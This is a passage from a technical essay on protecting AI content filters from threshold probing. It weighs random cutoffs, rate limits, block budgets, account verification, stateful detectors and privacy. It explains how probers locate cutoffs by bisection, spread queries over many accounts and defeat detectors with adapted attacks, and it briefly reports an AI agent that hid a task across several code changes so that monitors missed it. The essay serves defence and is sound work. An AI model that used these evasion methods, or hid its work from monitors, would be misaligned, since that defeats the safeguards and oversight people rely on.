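Adding noise to every input reduces accuracy in order to hinder a few attackers. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes adding it only when the classifier's confidence is low. Most ordinary images get a confident answer and so receive no noise, while an attacker searching for the boundary has to pass through the uncertain region around it. This resembles the Philips idea of leaving decisions to chance only within a band.

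On CIFAR-10, adding noise to every image reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 82%, and the noise-aware attack from 2021 failed on 71% of the images tested. The new method, which adds noise only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.8, kept accuracy at 94%, but the attack failed on only 59% of images. Each failure rate comes from 100 images and could be off by about ten points, but the gain in accuracy is reliable. On ImageNet, the new method made almost no difference against this attack, which failed on 97% of images even without a defence.

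These experiments, from 2005 to 2023, all used images, so their results probably overstate how well randomness defends against threshold probing. Needing ten times as many queries can make an image attack impractical if it already takes thousands, but a search for one cutoff would grow only from seven queries to 70.

How well Zimmer and colleagues' idea would work for text depends on how many messages fall in the doubtful region. With overconfident guards like those Liu and colleagues tested, most test items would score outside a band around the threshold, so the band would conceal little, though it would also affect few honest users. Those it did affect would often be people whose messages only sound dangerous, such as security researchers or nurses asking about overdoses.

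### Equal posts, unequal results

Suppose two people post the same sentence, which scores 0.5 in a band from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one post appears. The only accurate explanation for the other person is that the decision was random. The filter can also block a milder item and allow a worse one. Under the straight-line rule, it blocks an item with a score of 0.45 a quarter of the time and allows one with a score of 0.55 a quarter of the time. If the two items get separate draws, there is a one in 16 chance that both happen.

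A defender of random thresholds can reply that fixed ones are arbitrary too. A fixed threshold of 0.5 always blocks a text that scores 0.501 and always allows one that scores 0.499, although no classifier can reliably tell them apart. With a random threshold, both have about the same chance of being blocked, so small differences in wording matter less. This is a reasonable argument about averages over many posts, but it is less convincing to a user whose only post may be blocked by chance.

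With a fixed rule, a user whose harmless message was blocked can show the result to the provider, which can reproduce the error and correct it. If the threshold is random, the message may well pass when the provider's staff try it, and the complaint looks unfounded. Developers have the same difficulty when they investigate a customer's report. Auditors who measure error rates on thousands of items are less affected, because the random decisions largely average out.

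Retries make the inequality worse. People who know that the filter is random can keep sending a message until it passes, while those who take the first block as final stay silent or rewrite their message. Spammers and other determined abusers are more likely to keep trying. A provider could instead send borderline messages to a slower, more accurate classifier or a human reviewer, so that the outcome depends on what the message says.

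## How far do rate limits and account rules slow a prober?

A random threshold makes a prober send more queries, which helps only if the provider limits how many they can send. A limit on speed does little, because a 47-query search takes less than an hour at one query a minute. A limit on blocked queries hinders a prober more, provided suspended accounts are hard to replace. Very large automated searches are easier to slow, but limits strict enough to stop them also hinder busy customers and auditors.

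### Four kinds of limit

A rate limit caps the number of requests in a short period, usually a minute, and resets when the period ends. A request budget caps the number of requests an account can ever make. A block budget caps only the requests that the filter blocks. Suspension disables the account for a week or permanently, often because its owner has used up a block budget.

OWASP recommends rate limits partly to slow the experiments that many attacks depend on. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours at one a minute. At that rate, a seven-query bisection takes seven minutes, and a 47-query search against a filter that reverses one reply in five takes 47 minutes. OWASP acknowledges that rate limits do not affect attacks that need only a few queries.

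Some attacks need far more queries. In 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that an automated attack using only blocked-or-allowed replies beat two leading filters with about 660,000 and 800,000 queries. For at least one of the filters, the test accounts were exempt from bans. At one query a minute, the attacks would take about 458 and 556 days.

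The table shows how four invented limits would affect a small, a medium and a very large search if the filter blocked about half the queries in each. That share is based on Debenedetti and colleagues' finding that at least half the queries were blocked in existing attacks on image classifiers.

| Limit on each account | 7 queries, 4 blocked | 47 queries, 23 blocked | 660,000 queries, half blocked |
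|---|---|---|---|
| One request a minute | 7 minutes | 47 minutes | 458 days |
| 10,000 requests in total | 1 account | 1 account | 66 accounts |
| Closure at the tenth block | 1 account | 3 accounts | 33,000 accounts |
| A week's suspension at every tenth block | no wait | 2 weeks | over 600 years |

None of these limits stops the seven-query search. The block budget is much stronger than the request budget against the largest search. A lifetime request budget also has a practical flaw, because a busy shop could use up 10,000 requests in a day.

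### What the large services allow

The default quotas of the large services allow far more than one request a minute. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a limit of 1,000 requests every ten seconds for its stand-alone filter, and Microsoft offers faster rates on request. Google Cloud allows 1,200 queries a minute for its stand-alone filter, Model Armor.

Amazon raised the limit for its standard filter to 50 calls a second in early 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025). AWS's *Quotas* lists a limit of 1,500 requests a minute for Amazon's newer scoring interface. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists limits of 250 to 5,000 requests a minute for the company's free moderation service, depending on the customer's tier. The two lowest tiers also have daily caps.

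| Service | Default limit | Time for 660,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,000 every 10 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| OpenAI, highest tier | 5,000 a minute | 2.2 hours |
| Amazon, standard filter | 50 a second | 3.7 hours |
| Amazon, newer interface | 1,500 a minute | 7.3 hours |
| Google, Model Armor | 1,200 a minute | 9.2 hours |
| OpenAI, second-lowest tier | 10,000 a day | 66 days |
| OpenAI, free tier | 5,000 a day | 132 days |

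These times are minimums, because some services also limit the amount of text. OpenAI's highest tier allows 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, so a customer can reach 5,000 requests a minute only if the requests average 100 tokens or fewer. But even on the free tier, 47 short queries take only about 11 seconds.

Microsoft's free tier has the same rate limit as its paid tier, but its monthly allowance is only 5,000 text records, each of up to 1,000 characters. A customer could use these up in 50 seconds and would then have to wait for the next month's allowance. At 5,000 queries a month, 660,000 queries would take 11 years, but one month's allowance is enough for more than 700 seven-query searches.

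Providers set these quotas mainly to keep their services available. Google Cloud says its quotas are meant to ensure fairness and prevent overload. OpenAI also mentions abuse, but its example is someone flooding the service with requests. AWS raised its quota so that customers could handle more traffic, whereas a defence against probing would need a lower quota.

### Limits per user, per customer and in total

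All the quotas in the table apply to customers, not to the people who use their applications. OpenAI sets its rate limits for each organisation and project, Google for each project, and AWS for each account in each region. Google says one project's use does not reduce another's quota, so a customer with three projects has three quotas. However, Google can limit how many projects a customer creates.

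An end user of a shop's chat assistant has no individual limit unless the developer sets one. OpenAI advises developers to cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly use, and to cut off or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap. A developer can set a much stricter limit than a provider can, because one person typing questions rarely needs hundreds of replies a day. With a cap of 200 messages a day, one user would need nine years to send 660,000 queries, though a prober looking for a single cutoff would still finish in a morning.

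OWASP recommends combining limits for each user with a cap on total use, which also limits an attacker with many accounts. Suppose an application normally handles 100,000 messages a day and has a cap of 150,000. If ordinary users send their usual number, the attacker's accounts can send only 50,000 a day between them, so 660,000 queries would take about two weeks. But an attacker who uses all the spare capacity leaves none for busy days, when ordinary users may be refused service.

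A cap on total messages does not slow a small search, because seven messages add almost nothing to a day's traffic of 100,000, whether they come from one account or seven.

### Counting blocks

A block budget is most useful when combined with a random threshold, because a user limited to ten blocks cannot finish the 47-query search from one account.

Closing accounts after repeated blocks also limits retries. If the provider closes an account at the third block, an item that a random threshold blocks 90% of the time on each attempt has a 27% chance of getting through, compared with 65% if the prober can try ten times.

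OpenAI's enforcement rules work somewhat like a block budget. According to OpenAI, a classifier rates the risk of each request to its main models. An organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI does not say how many requests trigger these penalties, which makes it harder for a prober to stop just short of the limit.

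Developers can send OpenAI a safety identifier, a coded label for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole application. OpenAI may first delay that person's answers while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident that a violation occurred, it blocks the identifier completely, and it currently has no way to undo the block.

This scheme covers only some kinds of harm. OpenAI says it may currently restrict identifiers for suspicious activity involving biology or chemistry, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes similar rules for its models with strong hacking abilities. Neither page mentions insults or violent fiction, so a prober measuring the cutoff for hate speech might never trigger these checks. For ChatGPT, its consumer product, OpenAI says it may temporarily suspend accounts for a wider range of reasons, including some involving violence, and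 may permanently close them for repeated misuse.

A company that rents out a stand-alone filter can hardly use a block budget. Its customers include forums and social networks that send it harmful posts all day to have them blocked, so a prober who rents the same filter looks much like any other customer. Only the developer of the target application can usefully count blocks for each user.

Bans can still make a large attack much harder. UK AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard OpenAI account would probably have led to a ban. Its result shows that the filter's replies contained enough information for the attack to succeed, but not whether an attacker with ordinary accounts could have collected that information.

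### Thousands of accounts

A prober can get around a per-account limit by using more accounts. Even if each account is allowed only one block, five accounts are enough to search 100 levels as fast as an unrestricted bisection.

The best public evidence on large networks of accounts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, allegedly to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

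A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases up to August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged about 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, which is within OWASP's limit of one request a minute.

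Another, much slower network sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Anthropic attributed the requests to the Chinese developer Moonshot. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, so no reasonable limit on individual accounts would have slowed the network. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, and China's Commerce Ministry has said that accusations of large-scale distillation have no factual or legal basis.

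A prober searching for a filter's cutoff could spread queries across accounts, as these networks did to collect answers. Divided among 5,380 accounts, 660,000 queries come to about 123 each. At one query a minute per account, they would take about two hours instead of 458 days with one account, if the search could run in parallel. A search in which each query depends on the last reply would gain less, though it could still switch accounts between queries.

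A permanent block budget would work better. If the provider closed each account at its tenth block, 5,380 accounts could cause 53,800 blocks, about a sixth of the 330,000 the large search would need. Even 20,000 accounts would not be enough. The attacker would have to keep buying or creating replacements to finish, so how well a block budget works depends largely on how much a new account costs.

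### Making accounts harder to replace

OWASP suggests making that harder with puzzles that are hard for software to solve, a second login step such as a code sent to a phone, or identity checks. Anthropic has introduced identity checks for some uses of Claude. These require a physical government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

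Identity checks mainly help after a ban, because the provider can recognise a banned person who tries to come back. This makes a block budget for each account closer to a budget for each person. The checks do not reveal intent, so a prober with a valid passport can still run a seven-query search. Attackers can also use stolen accounts or pay other people to verify for them, but 33,000 verified accounts should be much harder to obtain than 33,000 email addresses.

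These checks also create a collection of sensitive documents. Anthropic says its verification partner, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal, and does not use them to train models. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates are concerned about AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of users, and that Anthropic has not said how widely it will apply the checks.

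Checking every user's identity seems excessive for an ordinary content filter. A shop that required identification from people asking its assistant about delivery times would lose customers. Identity checks are easier to justify for accounts that send very large volumes of requests or use models with dangerous capabilities.

### What strict limits cost honest users

High-volume customers notice tight quotas first. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a developer complained about the cap of 10,000 moderation requests a day, or about seven a minute. The developer needed roughly ten times as many and was willing to pay, but the service is free, so reaching a higher tier would have meant buying unneeded credit. At 10,000 requests a day, a 660,000-query search would take 66 days. Raising the cap to meet this developer's needs would cut that to about a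 week.

OWASP lists services where rate limits may be impractical, such as emergency dispatch, fraud detection and security systems that must check all traffic. A filter that protects one of these needs some other defence.

A rate limit on an internet address applies jointly to everyone who shares it. OWASP suggests limiting by address or by a device's technical characteristics when an application has no reliable logins. Suppose 200 pupils at a school share an address and each send ten messages in an hour. Together they send about 33 messages a minute, far above a limit of one a minute. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, it blocks 20 of theirs, and they reach a limit of ten blocks per address in half an hour. A prober can often get a new address by switching from home broadband to mobile data.

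Even a budget for each person can be unfair if blocks never expire. At the same error rate, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a day gets one block every two days and loses the account in less than three weeks. Resetting the count each day would protect this person almost completely, but it would also renew the attackers' allowance. A network of 5,380 accounts could then cause 330,000 blocks in about six days. A compromise is to let isolated blocks expire but count repeated bursts permanently, and to warn the user before closing the account.

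Suspending a whole application is the bluntest response. *Unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, on a Microsoft support forum, describes how a customer lost all access to an OpenAI model service on Microsoft's cloud. The customer denied breaking the rules, suggested that medical students might have uploaded study material with explicit terms, and had expected Microsoft to refuse the individual request rather than cut off everyone. This is only the customer's side of the dispute, but it shows why identifying individual users matters. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends safety identifiers partly because they reduce the chance that one person's misuse will disrupt the whole organisation.

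Rate limits and account rules also restrict researchers. The five million queries that Hartmann and colleagues sent would have taken nine and a half years at one a minute. Someone studying a filter's errors also has to send it many harmful items, so their account can look worse than an attacker's. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research, and it offers appeals and a reviewed programme for trusted users. Anthropic has tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts because fraudulent accounts most often came through these routes, so honest researchers now face more checks too.

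A provider can give vetted researchers separate accounts with higher quotas and no automatic bans. Auditors can use these accounts to measure the filter's errors thoroughly, but not to learn how soon the provider would have stopped an ordinary user who sent the same items. That requires a second, smaller test on a standard account, run with the provider's permission but without warning the staff who handle suspensions.

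## Can a service tell that it is being probed?

A service can often detect a long automated search, but a search of two to seven queries usually ends before it leaves enough evidence. Detection is harder for text than for images, and harder still if the prober uses several accounts. Because probers are rare, most accounts that even a good detector flags will belong to honest users, so an alarm justifies reviewing an account but not closing it.

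Stateful detection looks for an attack across a series of queries, whereas quotas and block budgets only count them. *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, by Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, develops this idea for watermark detectors by adding a second detector that monitors the queries sent to the first. The second detector can look for two signs of a search: many queries close to the decision boundary, and queries that lie along a line between a blocked item and an allowed one. It changes nothing until it raises an alarm, whereas a random threshold, or noise at low confidence, affects honest users all the time.

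### Queries close to the boundary

The bisection that found a cutoff at level 67 tested levels 50, 75, 62, 68, 65, 66 and 67. Four of its seven queries were within two levels of the cutoff. If only 1% of ordinary messages scored that close to it, and an honest user's messages were independent, the chance of four or more out of seven falling in this range would be about one in three million.

But one person's messages are not independent. A crime writer may describe violence all day, and if 30% of their messages score close to the cutoff, the chance rises to about one in eight. A detector that looks only for scores near the cutoff will therefore flag people whose ordinary work falls there.

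A service can check how close queries score to the cutoff with little extra computation, because the filter has already calculated the scores. This check works for text as well as images. However, some searches send few queries near the cutoff. A prober who climbs one level at a time from level 1 to a cutoff at 67 sends 64 queries from further away and only three from within two levels. For a filter with four settings, two queries are enough to find the one in use, and both scores can fall well inside their levels.

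### Queries along a line

When a prober bisects between a blocked picture and an allowed one, each query has the form

query = ψ × blocked image + (1 − ψ) × allowed image + rounding error

where ψ is between 0 and 1. Honest users' pictures practically never line up like this. A picture consists of thousands of numbers, and a third unrelated picture has almost no chance of falling on the line between two others.

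Tondi and colleagues detect such lines by calculating the covariance of each pair of images in a batch, which measures how far their pixel values vary together. Suppose the two original images are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The covariances for these two images and their midpoint, ignoring rounding errors, are:

| | Blocked image | Allowed image | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked image | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
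| Allowed image | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The determinant of this table, a single number calculated from all nine entries, is 0. Three unrelated images would give a determinant of 1. Rounding errors with a variance of 0.1 would raise the determinant from 0 to 0.1, still much lower than 1. The simplest detector raises an alarm if the determinant is too small. A variant also takes the images' average variance into account.

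Another detector uses the table's smallest eigenvalue, which measures how close a weighted combination of the images can come to cancelling out. Here, adding half the blocked image to half the allowed image and subtracting the midpoint leaves only the rounding error. This detector worked best when the images had many more pixels than the batch had queries.

A prober who knows about the detector can hide the blended images among ordinary ones. Tondi and colleagues estimate that checking every possible group of queries for a line, in a batch of only 50, would take more than 892 years at a million calculations a second. The determinant and the eigenvalue avoid this search because they are computed from the whole batch at once. In simulations, the detectors found three aligned queries among 297 ordinary ones.

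That result came from artificial images, each made of 400 random numbers whose variance was ten times that of the rounding error. In another simulation, with smaller images and a variance only 1.2 times that of the error, the practical detectors did little better than guessing. Detection became easier with larger images and harder with larger batches.

Tests on small blocks cut from 1,338 photographs followed the same pattern, but the detectors were far from fully separating attacks from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.69 means no overlap, the eigenvalue detector scored 0.15 for blocks of 256 pixels and 0.26 for blocks of 4,096. Attacks should be easier to detect on full-size photographs. The researchers chose small blocks partly to make the differences between detectors visible.

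The method works equally well if the ordinary queries come from other people, so a service can look for images that lie on a line without knowing which account sent each one. Someone probing a text filter cannot blend items, so their queries need not lie on a line, and closeness to the boundary is the more useful of the two signs.

### Queries that resemble one another

A third approach is to store recent queries, compare each new one with them, and raise an alarm when too many are similar. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built such a detector for an image classifier. It works in four steps:

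1. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them.
2. The service stores these numbers separately for each account.
3. For each new image, the detector finds the 50 most similar ones in the account's history and averages their distances from it.
4. If the average is below a limit, the detector raises an alarm. The researchers set the limit so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

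In tests against two label-only attacks, the detector raised 288 alarms over about 14,720 queries for one and 6,377 over about 325,200 for the other. If each alarm closes an account, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture. When the attacker disguised each image before sending it, the attacks still caused at least 100 alarms on average.

Both attacks triggered about one alarm per 51 queries, close to the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier images for comparison. That is fast enough to flag an attack of thousands of queries early, but too slow for threshold probing. A seven-query bisection would finish long before the first possible alarm, and the 47-query search against a noisy filter would usually finish just before it.

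*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster system. It rounds the pixel values, divides the image into overlapping segments and calculates a hash, or short code, for each segment. Two nearly identical images share many codes, so the service can quickly find a match among millions of stored images. Blacklight detected most of the attacks tested after two to six queries, and the slowest to be detected took fewer than 40 on average.

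Because attackers can easily replace accounts, Blacklight compares queries across all accounts and rejects similar ones instead of banning the sender. None of the attacks succeeded against it, even when the attacker continued after the first detection. Attackers who continued in this way against Chen and colleagues' detector succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, later found that attacks adapted to such defences succeeded almost 100% of the time against four of them, including these two. Earlier attacks had almost never beaten the best of the four. A provider should therefore check whether anyone has tested a detector against attackers who expected it.

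No similarity detector can find a search that the prober runs in a rented account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for attacks prepared on a similar model.

### The trade-off with false alarms

A detector that counts more queries as similar will catch more probers but also flag more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put a mathematical limit on how well such detectors can do. Their simplest model reduces each query to a number, rounds it to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if an earlier query rounded to the same one. The attacker starts with an ordinary query and adds random changes of typical size β. If F is the false-positive rate, the detection rate can be at most

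1 − 2 × (1 − Φ(1 / 2β)) × (1 − F)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below z. The table gives the limit for three sizes of change.

| Typical size of the changes (β) | Highest detection rate if F = 0.1% | Highest detection rate if F = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 71% |
| 1 | 38% | 44% |

In this model, accepting 100 times as many false alarms raises the limit by only a few points, while spreading the queries further apart lowers it a lot. Hooda and colleagues proved a similar limit for more realistic detectors. They also tested Blacklight and another detector, mostly on samples of a million images, and found the trade-off at every setting they tested.

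Someone attacking an image classifier compares nearby images to estimate in which direction to change a picture, and spreading the queries out makes this estimate less accurate. Spreading them out hardly affects a threshold prober, because the first two queries of a bisection are already 25 levels apart and each item can be a completely different text.

### What changes with text

Blacklight relies on honest users rarely submitting near-identical images, and Li and colleagues left extending it to language for future work. Near-identical text messages are common, since thousands of a shop's customers may ask "Where is my order?" on the same day. A detector that compares messages from all accounts therefore has to ignore harmless repetition, for example by comparing only messages that score near the threshold.

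Comparing the words themselves also works poorly. "The robot punched me" and "The machine hit me" mean nearly the same but share only two of six distinct words. "The robot punched me" and "The robot thanked me" share three of five, so by this measure they are more alike. OWASP also lists embeddings as a way to compare texts. They represent a text's meaning as numbers and can link paraphrases that share few words.

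However, linking paraphrases also links the attempts of honest users. Suppose a nurse asks about overdoses, gets blocked and rewords the question three times. The service receives four similar messages near the threshold, as it might from a prober.

What the user does after a message passes may be more revealing. The nurse now has an answer and no reason to ask for something worse, whereas a prober doing a bisection sends a more severe item after every pass and a milder one after every block. A detector could look for this pattern, but a prober could disguise it by reordering the queries, and a crime writer revising a scene might produce a similar pattern.

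Careful measurement also makes a prober easier to detect, because the items in a good test series share a topic and style. A prober who switches topics with every query is harder to detect but gets a less reliable result.

Recent research on text mostly concerns a different kind of series, in which someone splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a monitor could recognise people who did this. The measure was AUC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Judging one request at a time, the standard Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.60. Training it on examples of such requests raised this to 0.76.

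The researchers then had the monitor store up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, from a history of between 10 and 400, and judge them together. This raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a much larger general-purpose model.

Keeping the most suspicious messages worked better than keeping the latest ones, because a user can push old messages out of a fixed window by sending harmless filler. But filler still caused many more false alarms with every classifier tested. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a paper on comparing such monitors, cites a similar finding about an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several software changes. Monitors given more history missed the task, while one that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

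A threshold search should be easier to recognise than a split-up task in one respect, because about half of its queries get blocked, while every piece of a split-up task is meant to pass. But a search can be much shorter than the histories in these tests. None of this work measured how well a monitor detects threshold probing of a text filter.

### Searches spread over several accounts

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a person's queries back to that person, even across sessions. If a prober sends the seven queries of a bisection from seven different accounts, the provider sees what look like seven people who each sent one message, and some of those messages are borderline.

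*Magnet* (2026) argues for monitoring the person or group behind several sessions instead of each session alone. In 1,080 test runs on nine models, attacks on split-up tasks succeeded 37.4% of the time on average, and the models refused less often when the requests came through separate sessions. Splitting the requests did not help against every model, but it worked well enough on some to justify monitoring across sessions.

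Probing is difficult to detect when nothing connects the accounts. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of help. They limited each policy to refusing at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On types of task that the defences had not seen before, every policy within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them by the second. One policy, adapted from a published method that groups similar conversations across accounts, blocked nothing when set to stay within the limits.

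Most of the monitors could very reliably detect whether a request supplied part of a forbidden task, but they could not distinguish attackers from honest users who wanted the same thing. Some had seemed almost perfect at this second task until the researchers noticed that every honest request began with the same 162 characters. Once they removed this text, the monitors did no better than chance.

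Sun and colleagues also considered an ideal policy that knew exactly what each request supplied. To stop every attack, it had to refuse 22% to 25% of the honest requests for the same things. They conclude that better language understanding alone cannot solve the problem, and the provider also needs either separate evidence, such as reliable links between accounts, or a way to make new accounts costly.

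Threshold probing presents the same difficulty, although these figures may not apply to it. Similar borderline messages from seven new accounts would look suspicious if such messages were otherwise rare, but they would be almost impossible to pick out if a news event had prompted hundreds of people to ask about the same topic.

### A thousand honest accounts and 90 probers

Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 100 probers. A seemingly accurate detector that flags 90% of the probers and only 0.1% of the honest accounts would flag 90 probers and 1,000 honest accounts. Only about one in 12 flagged accounts would belong to a prober.

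| Detector | Probers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are probers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false positives | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100% detection, 0.1% false positives | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false positives | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 45% detection, 0.001% false positives | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Catching every prober would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, but cutting false positives tenfold would raise it to nearly half. This is why *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate as a key measure. A company can realistically stop or investigate only a small fraction of its harmless traffic.

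It also matters whether the false-positive rate is per account or per image. In the example, 0.1% is the share of honest accounts flagged over the whole period, whereas Chen and colleagues' 0.1% is the share of individual images flagged. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of causing at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. The researchers say a real service may need a lower rate.

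A second check on the flagged accounts can help. If it confirms 90% of the probers and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest accounts, 81 probers and 10 honest accounts remain. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a crime writer who triggers a check for borderline scores will probably also trigger one for similar messages.

Honest users are more likely to be flagged if they do systematic testing or research, which OWASP warns can look like an attack. A provider could let customers register tests of their own settings in advance.

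### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the response comes in time and does not do too much harm when the alarm is false.

| Response | Effect on a prober | Effect on an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | usually too late to stop a short search | staff may read private messages |
| Slower replies | little effect on seven queries, a large one on thousands | longer waits |
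| A stricter cutoff for the account | distorts the rest of the search | more harmless messages blocked |
| Suspension | stops the search from that account | loss of the service |

Human review handles unusual cases best, but it is slow. If checking an account takes ten minutes, checking the 1,090 alarms in the example takes about 180 hours. A prober who needs only seven queries will finish long before then. Review makes more sense for long attacks, such as UK AISI's, and for deciding whether to suspend an account.

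A service can slow its replies automatically and easily reverse the change. Like a rate limit, this hinders only long searches. An honest user flagged by mistake may not even realise why the service is slow.

A stricter cutoff can mislead the prober, but only if the alarm comes early. Suppose the true cutoff is 67, and the service lowers it to 57 for that account after three queries of the bisection. The prober already knows that the filter allowed level 62 and blocked level 75. The filter now blocks every level they test in between, so they conclude that the cutoff is 63. If the alarm comes after five queries, only three cutoffs remain possible, and they conclude that it is 66, which is one level off. They can discover the change by sending level 62 again, because the filter now blocks it.

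Tondi and colleagues suggest a related response, in which the service switches to a more complicated way of making decisions. Blacklight rejects similar queries, which would also give a prober false blocks if the rejections looked like ordinary ones. The nurse who rewords a wrongly blocked question would then be blocked again because the new question resembles the first.

Suspension is the most harmful response to a false alarm. A suspended prober also learns that the service has noticed them, and an immediate ban may reveal which query caused the alarm. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning the account. That is reasonable for an attack that needs thousands of queries, but a threshold search could finish during the delay.

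OWASP recommends basing the response on how certain the detection is and how much harm the attack could do. Sometimes logging the event is enough. When 11 out of 12 alarms are false, a provider could first run a second automatic check, then slow the accounts that remain suspicious, and leave suspension to a human reviewer. A prober might still find the cutoff, but the provider would avoid wrongly punishing a thousand people.

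### Logs and privacy

A service cannot recognise a series of queries unless it keeps some record of the earlier ones. How much it needs to keep depends on the method.

| Method | What the service keeps for each query | What the record can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the boundary | account, time, category and score | that someone wrote borderline messages about self-harm, for example |
| Search along a line | the recent images | everything in the pictures |
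| Similarity by hashes | a set of short codes | whether someone sent a particular known item |
| Similarity by embeddings | a few hundred numbers | roughly what the message was about |
| Human review | the original text or image | everything the person sent |

Checking for closeness is the least intrusive because it needs no text, though the scores can be sensitive. Hashes and embeddings take less space than images. Ten million messages, each stored as 256 four-byte numbers, would need about 10 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues point out that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason they keep only the shorter representations.

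OWASP also recommends recording the model version and any filtering action. The log should include the customer's settings too, because an investigator can interpret a threshold search only by knowing the cutoff in force at the time. Otherwise, the investigator could mistake a change the customer made to the settings for the effect of a search, or miss that the queries were close to the cutoff.

The service also has to decide how long to keep the records. Li and colleagues suggest clearing Blacklight's store every day or two. This would make little difference to detecting a fast attack, but a patient prober could send one query a day and finish a seven-query search in a week, with no more than one or two queries in the store at any time. Keeping records for a month would put all seven in the store together, but the service would also be keeping a month of every other user's queries.

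Borderline messages need care because they can be about violence, sex or suicide. A monitor like Brown and colleagues' keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious messages, and these may be the ones the user would least want a stranger to read. A service can reduce this privacy risk by deleting the text of messages sooner than their scores, letting reviewers see the text only after an alarm, and recording who looked at it.

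The provider and the customer also see different parts of a search for the cutoff. A customer such as a shop is better placed to monitor its individual users, while the provider is better placed to notice someone testing hundreds of graded items through their own account. The two would have to share identifiers or message records to connect what they see.

Linking accounts requires still more data, such as payment details, internet addresses or identity documents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger identification reduces users' access and privacy. This affects all one million honest users in the example, including the 999,000 whom the detector never flags.

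## Should the cutoff be kept secret?

A secret cutoff hinders people who never test the filter, but a prober can find it in a few queries. Probers gain most from exact scores, and a published cutoff of 0.6 would mean little to someone who can't see how the filter scores a message. Honest users gain more from a clear written policy and a reason for each block than from knowing the cutoff.

### The case for secrecy

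People who know the cutoff can place content just below it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would no longer predict much about how well a child would do.

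Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. The designer first publishes a classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their input. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, and changing the input subtracts some amount from that payoff. A rejected person gains 2 by getting accepted, so they make the change only if it subtracts less than 2. The designer anticipates this and chooses the classifier that will make the fewest errors once everyone has responded.

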